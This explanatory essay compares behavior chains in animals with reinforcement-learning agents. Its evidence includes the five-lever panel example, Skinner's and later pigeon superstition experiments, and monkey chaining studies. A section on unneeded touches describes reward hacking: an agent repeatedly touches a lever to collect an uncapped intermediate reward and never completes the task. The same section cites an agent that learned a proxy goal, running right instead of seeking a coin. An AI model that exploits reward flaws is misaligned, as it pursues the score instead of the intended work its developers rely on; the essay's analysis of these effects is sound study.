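# Incidental behaviors learned when agents are trained with chained rewards

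## What are incidental behaviors, and how are chains of behavior trained?

An incidental behavior is one that a task does not need and the trainer did not intend, but that training made more frequent or left in place. Animals pick up such behaviors, and so do reinforcement-learning agents, which are computer programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Long tasks are a good place to look for incidental behaviors because trainers and programmers often teach these tasks in steps, with a signal or reward for each step, and any of these can strengthen whatever the learner happened to be doing at the time.

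In a simple example, a panel has five levers, A to E, and a light that starts out red. A learner gets food for pressing A, B, C and D in that order. Pressing A turns the light green, pressing B turns it blue, pressing C turns it white, and pressing D under the white light brings the food. Lever E does nothing. With enough practice, the learner presses the four levers in the right order every time, but on every run it also touches E between B and C. The touch takes a moment and changes nothing. We would like to know where it came from and why it persists, whether the learner is a rat, a monkey or a program.

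### Reinforcers, cues and links

The food is a reinforcer, an event that makes the behavior it follows more likely in future. Johansen, Killeen and colleagues (2009) explain in *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* that an event counts as a reinforcer because of the change in behavior that comes after it. A treat that doesn't change behavior is not a reinforcer, even if the trainer hoped it would be. The definition also doesn't limit the effect to behavior that someone meant to teach.

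*Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) defines a conditioned reinforcer as a neutral stimulus that becomes a reinforcer by being paired with an existing one. The standard example is a click. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner paired a clicking sound with food and then found that the click reinforced lever pressing without food.

The lights on the panel serve the same function as the click. For example, the blue light comes on right after the press on B, so it reinforces that press. It is also the cue for the next press, since C is the lever that works while the light is blue. A link is one act together with the cue that sets it off, such as pressing C when the light is blue. A behavior chain is a sequence of links in which each act produces the cue for the next and the last act produces the reinforcer. In *Chaining*, Weiss and Russo (2018)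 describe every step as having this double role, and add that the reinforcer at the end maintains all the responses before it.

A green light can become a reinforcer even when it is three presses away from food. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes this process for a chain of this kind. At first, only the final press is reinforced, because only that press leads directly to food. Because food repeatedly follows the white light, the light becomes a conditioned reinforcer. It then reinforces pressing C, which turns the light white. The blue light acquires value next, followed by the green light, which reinforces the first press. Without conditioned reinforcement, the learner would never get past the last link, because a correct press on A, B or C would bring it no more than a wrong one.

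In an experiment with monkeys, Hursh separated the effects of the signals, in both their roles, from the effect of the food (abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*). When Hursh removed the distinctive signal for the first or second act in a chain, the monkeys learned that act much more slowly. With all the signals removed, accuracy often fell to chance, even though food still followed each correct chain. When Hursh instead withheld the food and kept the signals, the monkeys learned the chain about as accurately as usual. Within a test session, at least, learning depended more on the signals than on the food.

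Practice may also merge neighboring links into a single unit. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* distinguishes chains, in which the reinforcer presumably acts on each response separately, from integrated units or "chunks", in which it acts on the whole sequence. Experiments with pigeons and rats suggest that two responses close together can form such a unit, but the results for longer sequences conflict. "Touch E, press C" is a two-response sequence, so a practiced learner may well perform it as one act, and food would then strengthen the pair as a whole.

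### Forward, backward and whole-task chaining

Forward chaining begins with the first link. The autism-treatment association ASAT gives the example of a child learning to make a sandwich. The instructor teaches the child to take out the bread until the child has mastered that, then to take out the baloney, and rewards each completed step. On the panel, the trainer would first give food for pressing A, then only for A followed by B, and so on until the learner presses all four.

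Backward chaining teaches the last step first. The instructor completes all the earlier steps and leaves the last one to the learner, whose own act then leads straight to the final reinforcer, as Jigsaw's *Chaining and Task Analysis Intro* (2025) points out. On the panel, a trainer can switch on the white light and wait for a press on D. Once the learner does this reliably, the trainer starts from the blue light, then from green, then from red.

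In whole-task chaining, also known as total-task chaining, the learner attempts every step from the first session, with help where needed. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Implementors' Fidelity of Instructional Strategies* describes children with autism who went through an entire handwashing routine once per session. The therapist gave each child three seconds to act before prompting, starting with the least intrusive prompt.

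### The same panel for a learning algorithm

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which an agent chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action. The state is the situation the agent faces, which on the panel is the color of the light. The actions are the five levers. The reward is a number, such as 1 when food arrives and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might press C under the blue light 70% of the time and touch E the other 30%.

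The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor, γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines γ as the weight on a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. If γ is 0.9 and the policy always presses the right lever, the white light has a value of 1, blue 0.9, green 0.81 and red about 0.73. These values correspond fairly well to the lights' conditioned reinforcement, which is strongest next to the food and weaker toward the start.

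The advantage of an action is how much better it does than a baseline. In the *Survey's* notation it is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the value the agent can expect if it takes action a and then returns to its policy. Touching E under the blue light wastes one step and leaves the light blue, so Q is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the advantage is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. Murphy's basic definition of value, however, sums rewards without a discount, which makes the advantage exactly zero, provided the run does not end before the agent reaches the food. So even an algorithm that used the true values would discourage the touch only mildly, or not at all, depending on the discount the programmer chose.

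In practice, algorithms have to estimate advantages from experience, and some give a single score to a whole attempt. In one method for training language models, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If an attempt at the panel earned more than its group's average, every action in it would get a positive score, including the touch.

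An untrained agent gets little guidance from a reward that comes only at the end of a task. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, for instance 0.2 each time the light changes to the next color. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level policy chooses subtasks, such as "get the light to blue", and lower-level policies carry them out, often receiving a separate reward for each subtask they complete. The version for language models is the process reward, which is given for individual steps of a model's work and not only for its final answer. Shaping theory, discussed in a later section, covers when adding such rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

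### What happens when the food stops

A trainer's click and a programmer's reward of 0.2 both arrive in the middle of a task, but the click depends on food to keep working. If the trainer withholds food for long enough, the click gradually loses its effect, a process called extinction. *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) warns trainers about this. According to Dorey and Cox, many clicker trainers guard against it with a strict rule that a reward should follow every click, even one made by mistake.

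Trained behavior can decline slowly after the reward stops. Lazarowski and colleagues taught dogs to sit when they found a target odor, then ran a session in which no dog received its usual ball. Dogs that had trained with a clicker, and still heard it, signaled the odor on about 98% of trials. Dogs that had trained with the ball alone, and now heard no click, signaled it on about 85%, and their rate fell as the session went on. The click itself seems to have reinforced the behavior, but a session with clicks also differs less from ordinary training than a silent one, so the dogs that heard clicks may have taken longer to notice the change. Dorey and Cox had already relayed this objection to experiments of this design. Their 2018 review of earlier studies concluded that nobody had yet shown clickers to be conditioned reinforcers in animal training. The dog experiment weakens that conclusion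 but doesn't quite overturn it.

A programmed intermediate reward does not depend on food. If the code adds 0.2 when the light turns blue, it will add 0.2 on every run until someone changes the code, even if the agent never finishes the chain. The learned value of the blue light is closer to the click than the programmed reward is. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating values, each state takes on a share of the reward's strength from the state after it, one step at a time, and Johansen and colleagues liken this to backward chaining. This learned value fades when the food stops and the agent keeps learning. An agent can have both a learned value and a fixed reward for the same light.

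### Three causes of the unneeded touch

At least three different histories could have led the learner to touch E, and they require different remedies. Watching the learner touch E is not enough to tell which history is responsible.

The learner may have brushed E by chance on its way to C in a few early runs, with food following shortly after. Psychologists call this adventitious reinforcement, the strengthening of an act by a reinforcer that followed it but did not depend on it. Johansen and colleagues give the example of a reinforcer that comes after four wrong responses and a right one, and strengthens all five. They explain that the right response usually becomes much stronger in the long run because only it consistently precedes the reinforcer. But once the learner touches E on every run, the touch precedes food as reliably as the press on C does, so it can stay strong too.

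Lazarowski and colleagues saw something similar in the dogs they trained without a clicker. Those dogs waited more than three seconds, on average, between a correct response and the ball, which left time for other movements, and one dog began lifting a paw whenever it signaled a find. Other dogs looked back at the trainer, but chance explains this less well because the ball came from there. Researchers disagree about how often chance pairing alone can create a behavior. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) find the evidence for it thin, including the evidence from Skinner's "superstitious" pigeons. If chance is the cause, learners trained separately should develop different unneeded behaviors, and some should develop none.

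A steady correlation, however, can lead training to reinforce a behavior that doesn't help. Suppose the learner does better on runs where it pauses after B to look at the light, and its paw tends to come to rest on E during the pause. The touch contributes nothing, but it is consistently more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so training that favors successful runs will also favor the touch. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use the term "hitchhiker trait" for a trait that the reward does not target but that training amplifies or suppresses because it goes along with what the training reinforces.

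Suppose half of all runs succeed, and the touch occurs in 70% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones, or 50% overall. One round of training then makes every successful run 1.2 times as likely and every failed run 0.8 times as likely. The touch will now occur in 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 of runs, an increase of four percentage points. Soubki and colleagues show that this change equals the covariance between the factor by which training multiplied each run's probability and whether the run contains the touch. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to track traits under natural selection.

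Soubki and colleagues also built a small simulation in which they controlled the correlation. A policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and reward depended only on a hidden quality of the action, not on the trait. Training made the trait more frequent when it was more common among high-quality actions and rarer when it was more common among poor ones, even though the reward rule stayed the same. The equation holds regardless of why the touch and the success go together. With the second cause, the correlation persists over many runs, whereas a lucky streak would average out. Ten learners on the same panel should therefore tend toward the same touch.

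Two behaviors can be so closely correlated during training that nobody notices which one the agent has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, but the two behaviors look identical as long as the coin stays in the same place.

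The remaining cause is a badly designed intermediate reward that directly rewards the incidental behavior. Suppose the programmer wants to help the agent get from B to C, and adds a reward of 0.2 for touching any lever while the light is blue. Pressing C at once now yields 0.2 plus the discounted food, 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Touching E first and then pressing C yields 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.19. Because the extra touch increases the total, an agent that learns it has made no error about the reward it was given. An animal trainer can do much the same by clicking when the animal touches E, believing the touch is the start of a reach for C. If the trainer also feeds the animal after every click, the animal gets food for the touch itself.

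If the program rewards no more than two contacts per run, the agent does best with one touch followed by C, and the food still arrives. If the program sets no limit, touching E forever is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which adds up to 2, more than any run that ends in food. An agent that settles on this has gone from adding an unneeded step to reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is given, without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is rewarded directly, so Soubki and colleagues distinguish it from hitchhiking, in which a trait can spread even when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. The difference between clicks and programmed rewards also matters most here. A rat that got only clicks for touching E, and no food, would eventually stop because the clicks would lose their power to reinforce, but the program will go on adding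 0.2.

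## Does accidental reinforcement really create new behavior?

Most of the case for chance pairing goes back to one short experiment. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put pigeons kept at 75% of their well-fed weight into a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper within reach and held it there for five seconds, whatever the birds were doing.

Six of the eight birds developed a behavior so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting it. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between food deliveries. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these behaviors at noticeable strength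 before the food deliveries began.

Skinner's explanation is a feedback loop. Suppose a bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears. The food strengthens turning, so the bird turns more during the next interval and is more likely to be turning when the hopper next appears, which strengthens turning again. If the bird spent 10% of its time turning at first and 30% after one such meal, the chance that the next meal arrives while it is turning has tripled.

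Extinction works against the loop, because every turn without food weakens turning a little. Skinner thought the interval between feedings mattered for this reason, since a shorter one leaves less time for unrewarded turns. The bird's behavior is also more predictable after a short interval. Pigeons do much the same few things two seconds after eating but could be doing almost anything after ten. Fifteen seconds worked very well and a minute much less so, although one bird with an established act kept doing it when Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes.

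The most striking evidence came from a bird that got food once a minute. The bird first moved its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this movement grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it mostly stopped. It started hopping again when the food returned. But when the food returned after a second extinction, the bird walked around the cage instead, and the hop never reappeared. If regular food triggered a fixed habit in pigeons, we would expect the same habit each time.

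However, that evidence comes from one bird, and the report leaves out important details. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner did not give the number of sessions, how he identified responses, or how close in time each response came to food. The last omission matters most because the whole explanation depends on that timing.

People tend to forget that Skinner also qualified his account by noting that a pigeon's behavior follows a fairly uniform course after each meal. Feeding pigeons every 15 seconds therefore in effect rewards whatever they often do 15 seconds after eating, which is closer to a steady correlation than to pure luck. Even on Skinner's own account, then, separately trained pigeons should resemble each other to some extent, and the dispute is about how much.

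### What pigeons do between meals

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded when each behavior occurred between feedings, which Skinner had not done. They gave four pigeons free food 64 times per session, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. An observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of activity, and the records showed how likely each was in every second after a feeding. On another schedule, two of these birds and two others had to peck a key to get food.

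With practice, each bird's behavior between meals settled into two phases. Soon after eating, when no more food was due, the bird performed what Staddon and Simmelhag call interim activities, such as turning, flapping its wings, pecking the floor or walking along the wall with the hopper. Later it switched to a terminal response, nearly always pecking at the wall around the food opening, and continued until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, the switch came six to eight seconds after the last meal.

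The interim activities rarely occurred just before food arrived, so it is hard to see how food could have reinforced them. They can also be a pigeon's most noticeable behavior, especially early in training. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner had sometimes observed interim activities and sometimes terminal ones. The hop was apparently terminal, because the bird paused after each meal and then hopped until the next.

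The way pecking first appeared is a more direct problem for Skinner's feedback loop. In their early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so by Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. Bird 49 did almost nothing else for seven sessions. In the eighth it abruptly stopped and began pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. It was still pecking when the free-food sessions ended.

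The pattern of interim and terminal acts also looked about the same whether the birds had to peck a key for food or received it regardless of what they did. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the pecking requirement may have mainly determined where the birds pecked, with much less effect on how often they pecked or what a peck looked like.

One possible explanation is stimulus substitution, an idea from Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. Food makes a pigeon peck, so a signal that reliably comes before food should come to make it peck too. Here the signal is the passage of time. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this fitted most of their birds but could not fully explain the results. The birds pecked at the wall and not at food, and one bird settled on keeping its head in the opening until the schedule changed. They proposed that one set of principles determines which behaviors a situation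 brings out, and that reinforcement then eliminates some of them. On this view, the movements that food acts on are not random.

### Chance, substitution or foraging?

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports nine experiments that compared chance pairing and stimulus substitution with a third possibility, that regular food sets off parts of a pigeon's natural food-seeking behavior. Timberlake and Lucas began with Skinner's schedule of food every 15 seconds, but used a larger chamber and coded each bird's behavior every three seconds.

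The four birds in the first experiment behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. This "wall-directed behavior" appeared within the first two sessions, which left little time for accidental reinforcement to shape the same behavior separately in each bird.

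Timberlake and Lucas then tested whether accidental reinforcement could maintain a behavior that birds had already learned. They trained two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, gradually stretching the time between rewards to 15 seconds. When food then came regardless of what the birds did, pecking and turning quickly declined and the usual wall-directed behavior took over. Skinner's loop should have kept the trained acts going, since they were the ones food was most likely to follow. The training did have some lasting effect, as the birds that had learned to turn moved around more than the others.

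They also repeated Skinner's retraining test with four birds instead of one. After 12 sessions without food, the birds stood almost motionless. When the food returned, they resumed their old wall-directed behavior, and no new act replaced it.

If chance pairing had been maintaining this behavior, a real reward for it should have made it much more common. In another experiment, each of four birds got food as soon as it had stayed close to the hopper for three seconds. Three of them spent a slightly smaller share of their time there, because they still walked away after each meal and the meals now came faster. When Timberlake and Lucas held the rate of food constant, they found no consistent change. They then reversed the rule for four untrained birds, so that a bird that went near the hopper lost its next meal. All four developed the behavior anyway. One kept it up, one soon switched to standing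 off to the side, and the other two gradually replaced most of it with circling and bobbing toward the middle of the chamber. The penalty changed what three of the birds did, but they switched to behaviors that other pigeons had already shown when food came regardless of behavior.

Stimulus substitution did not explain the results well either, because the birds hardly pecked. Timberlake and Lucas got some pecking with a different strain of pigeon. They also got some by running 50 sessions, after which two of four birds were pecking in about a fifth of the observations. In both cases, other behavior directed at the wall was more typical than pecking.

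The third explanation fits the circling best. Pigeons that feed on scattered seeds usually move on from a spot where they have just eaten. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, much as foraging pigeons do. The other two still spent time at a wall, though no food came from there. Timberlake and Lucas were not certain what the bobbing and bumping were for, but noted that young pigeons make similar movements when they beg for food.

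Later work with other species supports them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that ring-necked doves given free food behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when looking for food. Chance reinforcement would not explain why the behavior differed by species.

Skinner's account could still be partly right. "Wall-directed behavior" is a broad category, and Timberlake and Lucas acknowledge that their birds had recognizable styles, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more. The birds look alike if all of this counts as one pattern, but Skinner counted a neck swing as a separate behavior and so found differences between birds. Perhaps chance selects the style. If so, we would expect birds to grow less alike with practice, because different movements would be accidentally reinforced in each bird. Timberlake and Lucas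 had the impression that behavior instead started out more varied and then settled into the common pattern, but they admit that they could not evaluate this precisely.

### When a few rewards are enough

The best evidence on Skinner's side concerns an act that had already brought the birds food. Neuringer (1970) gave untrained pigeons grain for each of their first three pecks at a key, then delivered grain whether or not they pecked, according to the abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*. The pigeons kept pecking for about 50 sessions, and Neuringer concluded that superstitions are common in pigeons. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, lists one later replication attempt, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989, and records it as successful.

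Pecking produced the first three grain rewards, so they were not accidental. Neuringer's experiment is therefore much better evidence about whether free food can maintain a behavior than about whether it can create one.

Pecking a key is also an unusual act for a pigeon. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes how Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before each delivery of grain, without requiring the birds to do anything. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, and most began between trials 20 and 40. Staddon and Simmelhag recount that Williams and Williams later found that pigeons kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and canceled the food, which no reward for pecking, accidental or otherwise, can explain.

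Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that in Neuringer's study and others like it, lights accompanied the procedure and may have drawn the pecks by themselves. In Neuringer's experiment, each peck produced a flash of light. Gleeson and colleagues left out the flash and the pigeons still kept pecking, so the flash cannot be essential. But they also found that free grain rarely, if ever, arrived immediately after a peck. The pecking does persist, then, but Skinner's explanation for it works only if food can "follow" an act without coming immediately after it.

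Trained pecking does not usually persist once food is free, either. In several studies that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, pigeons learned to peck for food at intervals and then got free food at similar intervals. Their pecking often declined, sometimes almost to nothing. Timberlake and Lucas's two peck-trained birds also stopped pecking. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that pecking persisted in earlier reports because long training might have made it more dominant, or because a lit key might be an especially attractive target. Neuringer's birds had earned only three rewards, so long training cannot explain their persistence, and the lit key seems the better explanation.

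One reward can be enough to redirect behavior, at least in people. Hunter and Rosales-Ruiz (2019), in *The power of one reinforcer*, studied what some animal trainers call a "desperation-driven click". A trainer whose animal has gone a long time without a reward gives in and clicks for something other than the target behavior, and the animal may then keep doing it. In the study, college students went through a period without reinforcement and then received one reinforcer for interacting with a new object. Afterward, they spent at least as much time with that object as with one that had a longer history of reinforcement.

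The reward here depended on what the student did, so this is not strictly adventitious reinforcement. But it weakens one objection to Skinner, that a single lucky pairing would be too little to matter. The timing probably helps, because a learner whose usual behavior is no longer rewarded has less reason to return to it. A brief coincidence may therefore have more influence when rewards are scarce than when they are plentiful.

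Completely free rewards have had weaker effects on people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Ono in which 20 students had three levers to operate while rewards came on a timer. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior. Human studies are also harder to interpret, because people can convince themselves of a theory about the levers and act on it without the reward having strengthened any particular movement.

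Therapists have in effect tested the idea on a larger scale. To reduce problem behavior, they often deliver attention, food or breaks on a timer, whatever the client is doing. If accidental pairings easily kept behavior going, this treatment would regularly backfire. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that a meta-analysis found strong reductions in problem behavior, and that accidental strengthening seems to be rare. But most of these studies tracked only a few kinds of behavior, so they could have missed a new and harmless habit.

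### Can a pigeon tell what it caused?

A pigeon that pecks for free food might be failing to judge the contingency, meaning whether the food depends on the act. Or it might be able to tell, at least roughly, that its pecks make no difference, and peck anyway because a wasted peck does less harm than a missed meal. This would be a bias toward acting as if the food depended on pecking.

Killeen tried to separate them in 1978 by testing whether pigeons could tell if they had caused something to happen. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes the design and repeats it with some changes. In Killeen's experiment, a lit center key sometimes went off because the bird had pecked it and sometimes went off by itself. Two side keys then lit up. The right-hand key was the correct choice if the bird's peck had turned off the center key, and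 the left-hand key was correct otherwise. Correct choices could earn food. Killeen's pigeons were correct on 80–90% of trials.

The birds also favored whichever answer earned more food. For example, there might be only a 30% chance that a pigeon's peck turned off the light. If a correct "I did it" earns three units of food and a correct "I didn't" earns one, "I did it" earns an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units and "I didn't" earns 0.7. The bird therefore gets more food by answering "I did it", even though it probably wasn't responsible. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from biases of this kind and does not require an impaired ability to detect causes.

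Gomes-Ng and colleagues measured accuracy and bias separately. Accuracy, log d, is half the logarithm of the product of two ratios: right to wrong answers when the bird caused the event, and right to wrong answers when it did not. A score of zero means the bird is guessing. Bias, log b, uses the ratio of "I did it" to "I didn't" answers in each kind of trial, and is positive when the bird favors answering "I did it".

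Three imaginary pigeons show why both numbers are useful:

| Says "I did it" when it did | Says "I did it" when it didn't | Accuracy (log d) | Bias (log b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pigeon in the bottom row is slightly better than the one in the top row at telling the two situations apart, but it still treats half of the events it didn't cause as if it had caused them. Someone who watched only its mistakes might easily conclude that it couldn't tell the situations apart.

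The experiment used six pigeons and ran up to 80 trials a day. On each trial a blue center key was lit, and a timer ran out after an average of 30 seconds. On half the trials the bird's next peck then triggered an event, and on the other half the event happened immediately, without waiting for a peck. The event was the center key's light turning off, three seconds of food, or three seconds of darkness, depending on the phase of the experiment. Three of the birds used the left key to report that their peck had caused the event, and the other three used the right key.

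The pigeons were most accurate when the key went off, less accurate after darkness, and close to chance after food. Extra training, including sessions in which only the correct key was lit, did not significantly improve their accuracy. Food and darkness each lasted three seconds, and this delay before answering may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain why accuracy was lower after food than after darkness. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that food may disrupt memory of what came before it, or that a bird has to turn away from the keys to eat and so loses its place. With only six birds, the difference between food and the key going off was statistically clear, but the difference between food and darkness was not.

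This seems to support Skinner, whose birds were getting food, but Gomes-Ng and colleagues disagree. They argue that if superstition came from wrongly attributing food to one's own behavior, their pigeons should have tended to choose the "I did it" key. The pigeons had no such general tendency. All six preferred the right-hand key, perhaps because of how the perches were arranged, and that key meant "I did it" for only half of them.

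I don't think this settles it.

A pigeon that guesses without any bias will still wrongly credit itself with about half of the free food. Skinner's explanation also doesn't require the bird to judge anything, since he proposed that food strengthens the act before it, whether or not the bird could report the cause three seconds later. The experiment does show that a pigeon can have more than one reason to act as if it were in control, so superstitious-looking behavior is poor evidence that the animal has been fooled.

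When an event happened by itself, the birds were generally more likely to answer incorrectly if they had just pecked, though the effect was small and irregular for food. Skinner had in mind these cases, where a peck and an event nearly coincide.

### What chance can still do

The strong version of Skinner's claim, that free food can turn almost any passing movement into a lasting habit, has little support. The evidence for it is largely informal descriptions of a few birds, and in the two studies that recorded behavior systematically, the pigeons behaved much alike. The act that coincided most often with food sometimes disappeared, and acts that rarely coincided with it persisted.

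A weaker version of the claim holds up better. A few rewards can make one act more likely than its alternatives, and free food can sometimes sustain that act for a long time, especially if the animal readily does it around food. Past rewards can also affect which of several natural patterns an animal favors, as they did for the pigeons that had learned to turn. But accidental rewards can only act on what the animal already does, such as bobbing, circling and pecking in a hungry pigeon or scratching in a hungry chicken.

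This adds a possibility to check before attributing the touch on lever E to chance. A rat waiting for food might paw at whatever is nearest, and E might be in the way. A trainer could test this by giving an untrained rat the same lights and food on the same schedule, without requiring any presses. If that rat also touches E, the rat's own tendencies and the panel's layout probably explain the touch better than accidental reinforcement does. If it doesn't, the four required presses are the more likely source. Unlike Skinner's pigeons, the trained rat follows a sequence that reliably ends in food, and an unneeded act can become part of it.

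## How do unneeded acts become part of a chain?

An unneeded act can become part of a reinforced sequence just by coming shortly before a correct one. Psychologists call this superstitious chaining. The clearest demonstration comes from monkeys that had to learn a new sequence of lever presses in every session.

Boren and Devine (1968), in *The repeated acquisition of behavioral chains*, gave each monkey twelve levers in four groups of three. One lever in each group was correct, and the monkey got food for pressing the four correct levers in order. Bailey (2009) reports in *Mechanisms and Performance Measures in Mastery-Based Incremental Repeated Acquisition* that lights above the levers showed the three rhesus monkeys which group to work on, but not which lever was correct. The lights moved one group to the right as the monkey progressed. Boren and Devine also avoided simple patterns, so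 a monkey could not succeed by always choosing the left lever.

After enough practice, the monkeys made about the same number of errors on each new chain, so Boren and Devine could test how changing the procedure affected errors. They varied the timeout after a wrong press, which normally lasted 15 seconds, during which the chamber light went off and no press counted. Without a timeout, the monkeys made a great many errors, largely because superstitious responses had become part of the chain. Timeouts from one second to four minutes reduced the errors substantially.

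Suppose the left lever in the first group is correct, and a monkey presses the middle lever and then the left one. The lights move on to the next group perhaps a second after the wrong press. This change, a conditioned reinforcer, strengthens both presses. On the next run the monkey is more likely to press middle and then left, and the lights move on again. Going straight to the left lever would be quicker, but a monkey that always presses both never learns this.

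Some of these errors may also have come from a reasonable habit. A monkey that pressed left, middle and right in turn until the lights moved would make zero, one or two errors per group, or four per chain on average. It would get its food in every session without learning any of the chains. Lost time is probably not the main reason that timeouts help. A four-minute timeout would add 16 minutes to the wait for each piece of food, giving a hungry monkey good reason to drop the habit, but a one-second timeout also worked and would add only about four seconds.

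### What a timeout changes

A timeout separates the wrong press from the next correct one and gives the wrong press a visible consequence. Either effect could explain why the monkeys made fewer errors.

A later experiment with pigeons suggests that the critical factor is the change in what the bird sees, not how long the timeout after an error lasts. The birds had to learn a new two-step chain in each session, with the correct choices depending on colors and shapes, and the timeouts lasted from 0 to 90 seconds.

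A signal that immediately follows the wrong press and is never paired with food likely helps the animal tell that press from the right one. A plain delay provides no such cue. The animal may also keep pressing levers during the delay, which creates more unneeded acts for the next reinforcer to strengthen.

In *Repeated acquisition as a behavioral baseline* (1970), Thompson adapted the task for two pigeons. Three keys changed from yellow to green to red to white as the bird completed the steps. An error brought a 15-second timeout but did not send the bird back to the start. Errors fell during each session but did not quite reach zero, and Thompson saw no evidence that the remaining ones were superstitious. This fits the monkey results, but Thompson did not test the birds without a timeout, so we cannot tell whether they would then have developed superstitious chains.

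Thompson then made the keys white at every step but kept the correct sequence the same. Errors rose sharply. After 60 runs, one bird was only about as accurate as at the start of the previous session, when it was new to the sequence. Most of the extra errors came in the middle of the chain. Hursh later found something similar in monkeys. Both results suggest that clear signals for correct steps help keep errors out of a chain, as signals for wrong steps do.

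Later versions of the task often include the timeout from the start. In *Migratory Sleeplessness in the White-Crowned Sparrow*, for example, the keys went dark for five seconds after each error. The timeout is sensible for measuring learning, but it makes these experiments poorly suited to finding superstitious chains.

Even a perfect performance can depend on something the trainer did not mean to teach. In a second experiment, Boren and Devine put a single light over the correct lever. A monkey that ignored the light learned the chain as usual, but one that followed it pressed the levers in the right order without learning the order. When the light was gone, that monkey performed as if the sequence were new. The food had strengthened pressing whichever lever had a light over it.

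### How far back does a reinforcer act?

In these experiments, the wrong press comes one step before the correct one. Food can also strengthen earlier acts, but the effect weakens as the delay between the act and the food grows. Psychologists call this decline the delay-of-reinforcement gradient.

In *Reinforcement schedules*, Catania (1971) measured how much each peck before food contributes to pigeons' later pecking. The birds had to make a certain number of pecks for food, either all on one key or in a particular sequence on two keys. When Catania moved one of the required pecks to the other key, the total amount of pecking stayed the same, but some of it shifted to that key. More of it shifted when food followed the moved peck sooner. Each earlier peck therefore made its own contribution, which was larger the closer the peck was to the food.

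In Killeen (1994), *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, the gradient comes from the animal's memory of its own recent behavior. Each new response takes up a fixed share of this memory, β, and everything already there shrinks by the same proportion:

M(n) = β·y(n) + (1 − β)·M(n − 1)

Here y(n) is the relevant feature of the latest response, such as which key the bird pecked, and M(n) is the memory after that response. A reinforcer strengthens responses in proportion to their weight in this memory.

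To estimate β, Killeen trained four pigeons to peck faster in some weeks and slower in others. Food depended on a running average of the pauses between pecks, and Killeen varied how much weight this average gave to the latest pause. Training should work fastest when the average matches the bird's own memory, because the reward then goes to the behavior the bird remembers. Three birds changed fastest at a weight of 0.25, and the fourth at 0.5. A β of about 1/4 means a pigeon's memory covers roughly the last four responses.

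This also explains how a reward for the right act can have the wrong effect. Suppose a trainer wants fast pecking and rewards one short pause between pecks that comes after several long ones. Most of what the bird remembers is slow pecking, so the reward strengthens that instead.

We can apply the same weights to the learner that presses A and B, touches E, and then presses C and D:

| Act | Share of memory when the white light comes on | Share of memory when food arrives |
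|---|---|---|
| Press A | 11% | 8% |
| Press B | 14% | 11% |
| Touch E | 19% | 14% |
| Press C | 25% | 19% |
| Press D | not yet made | 25% |

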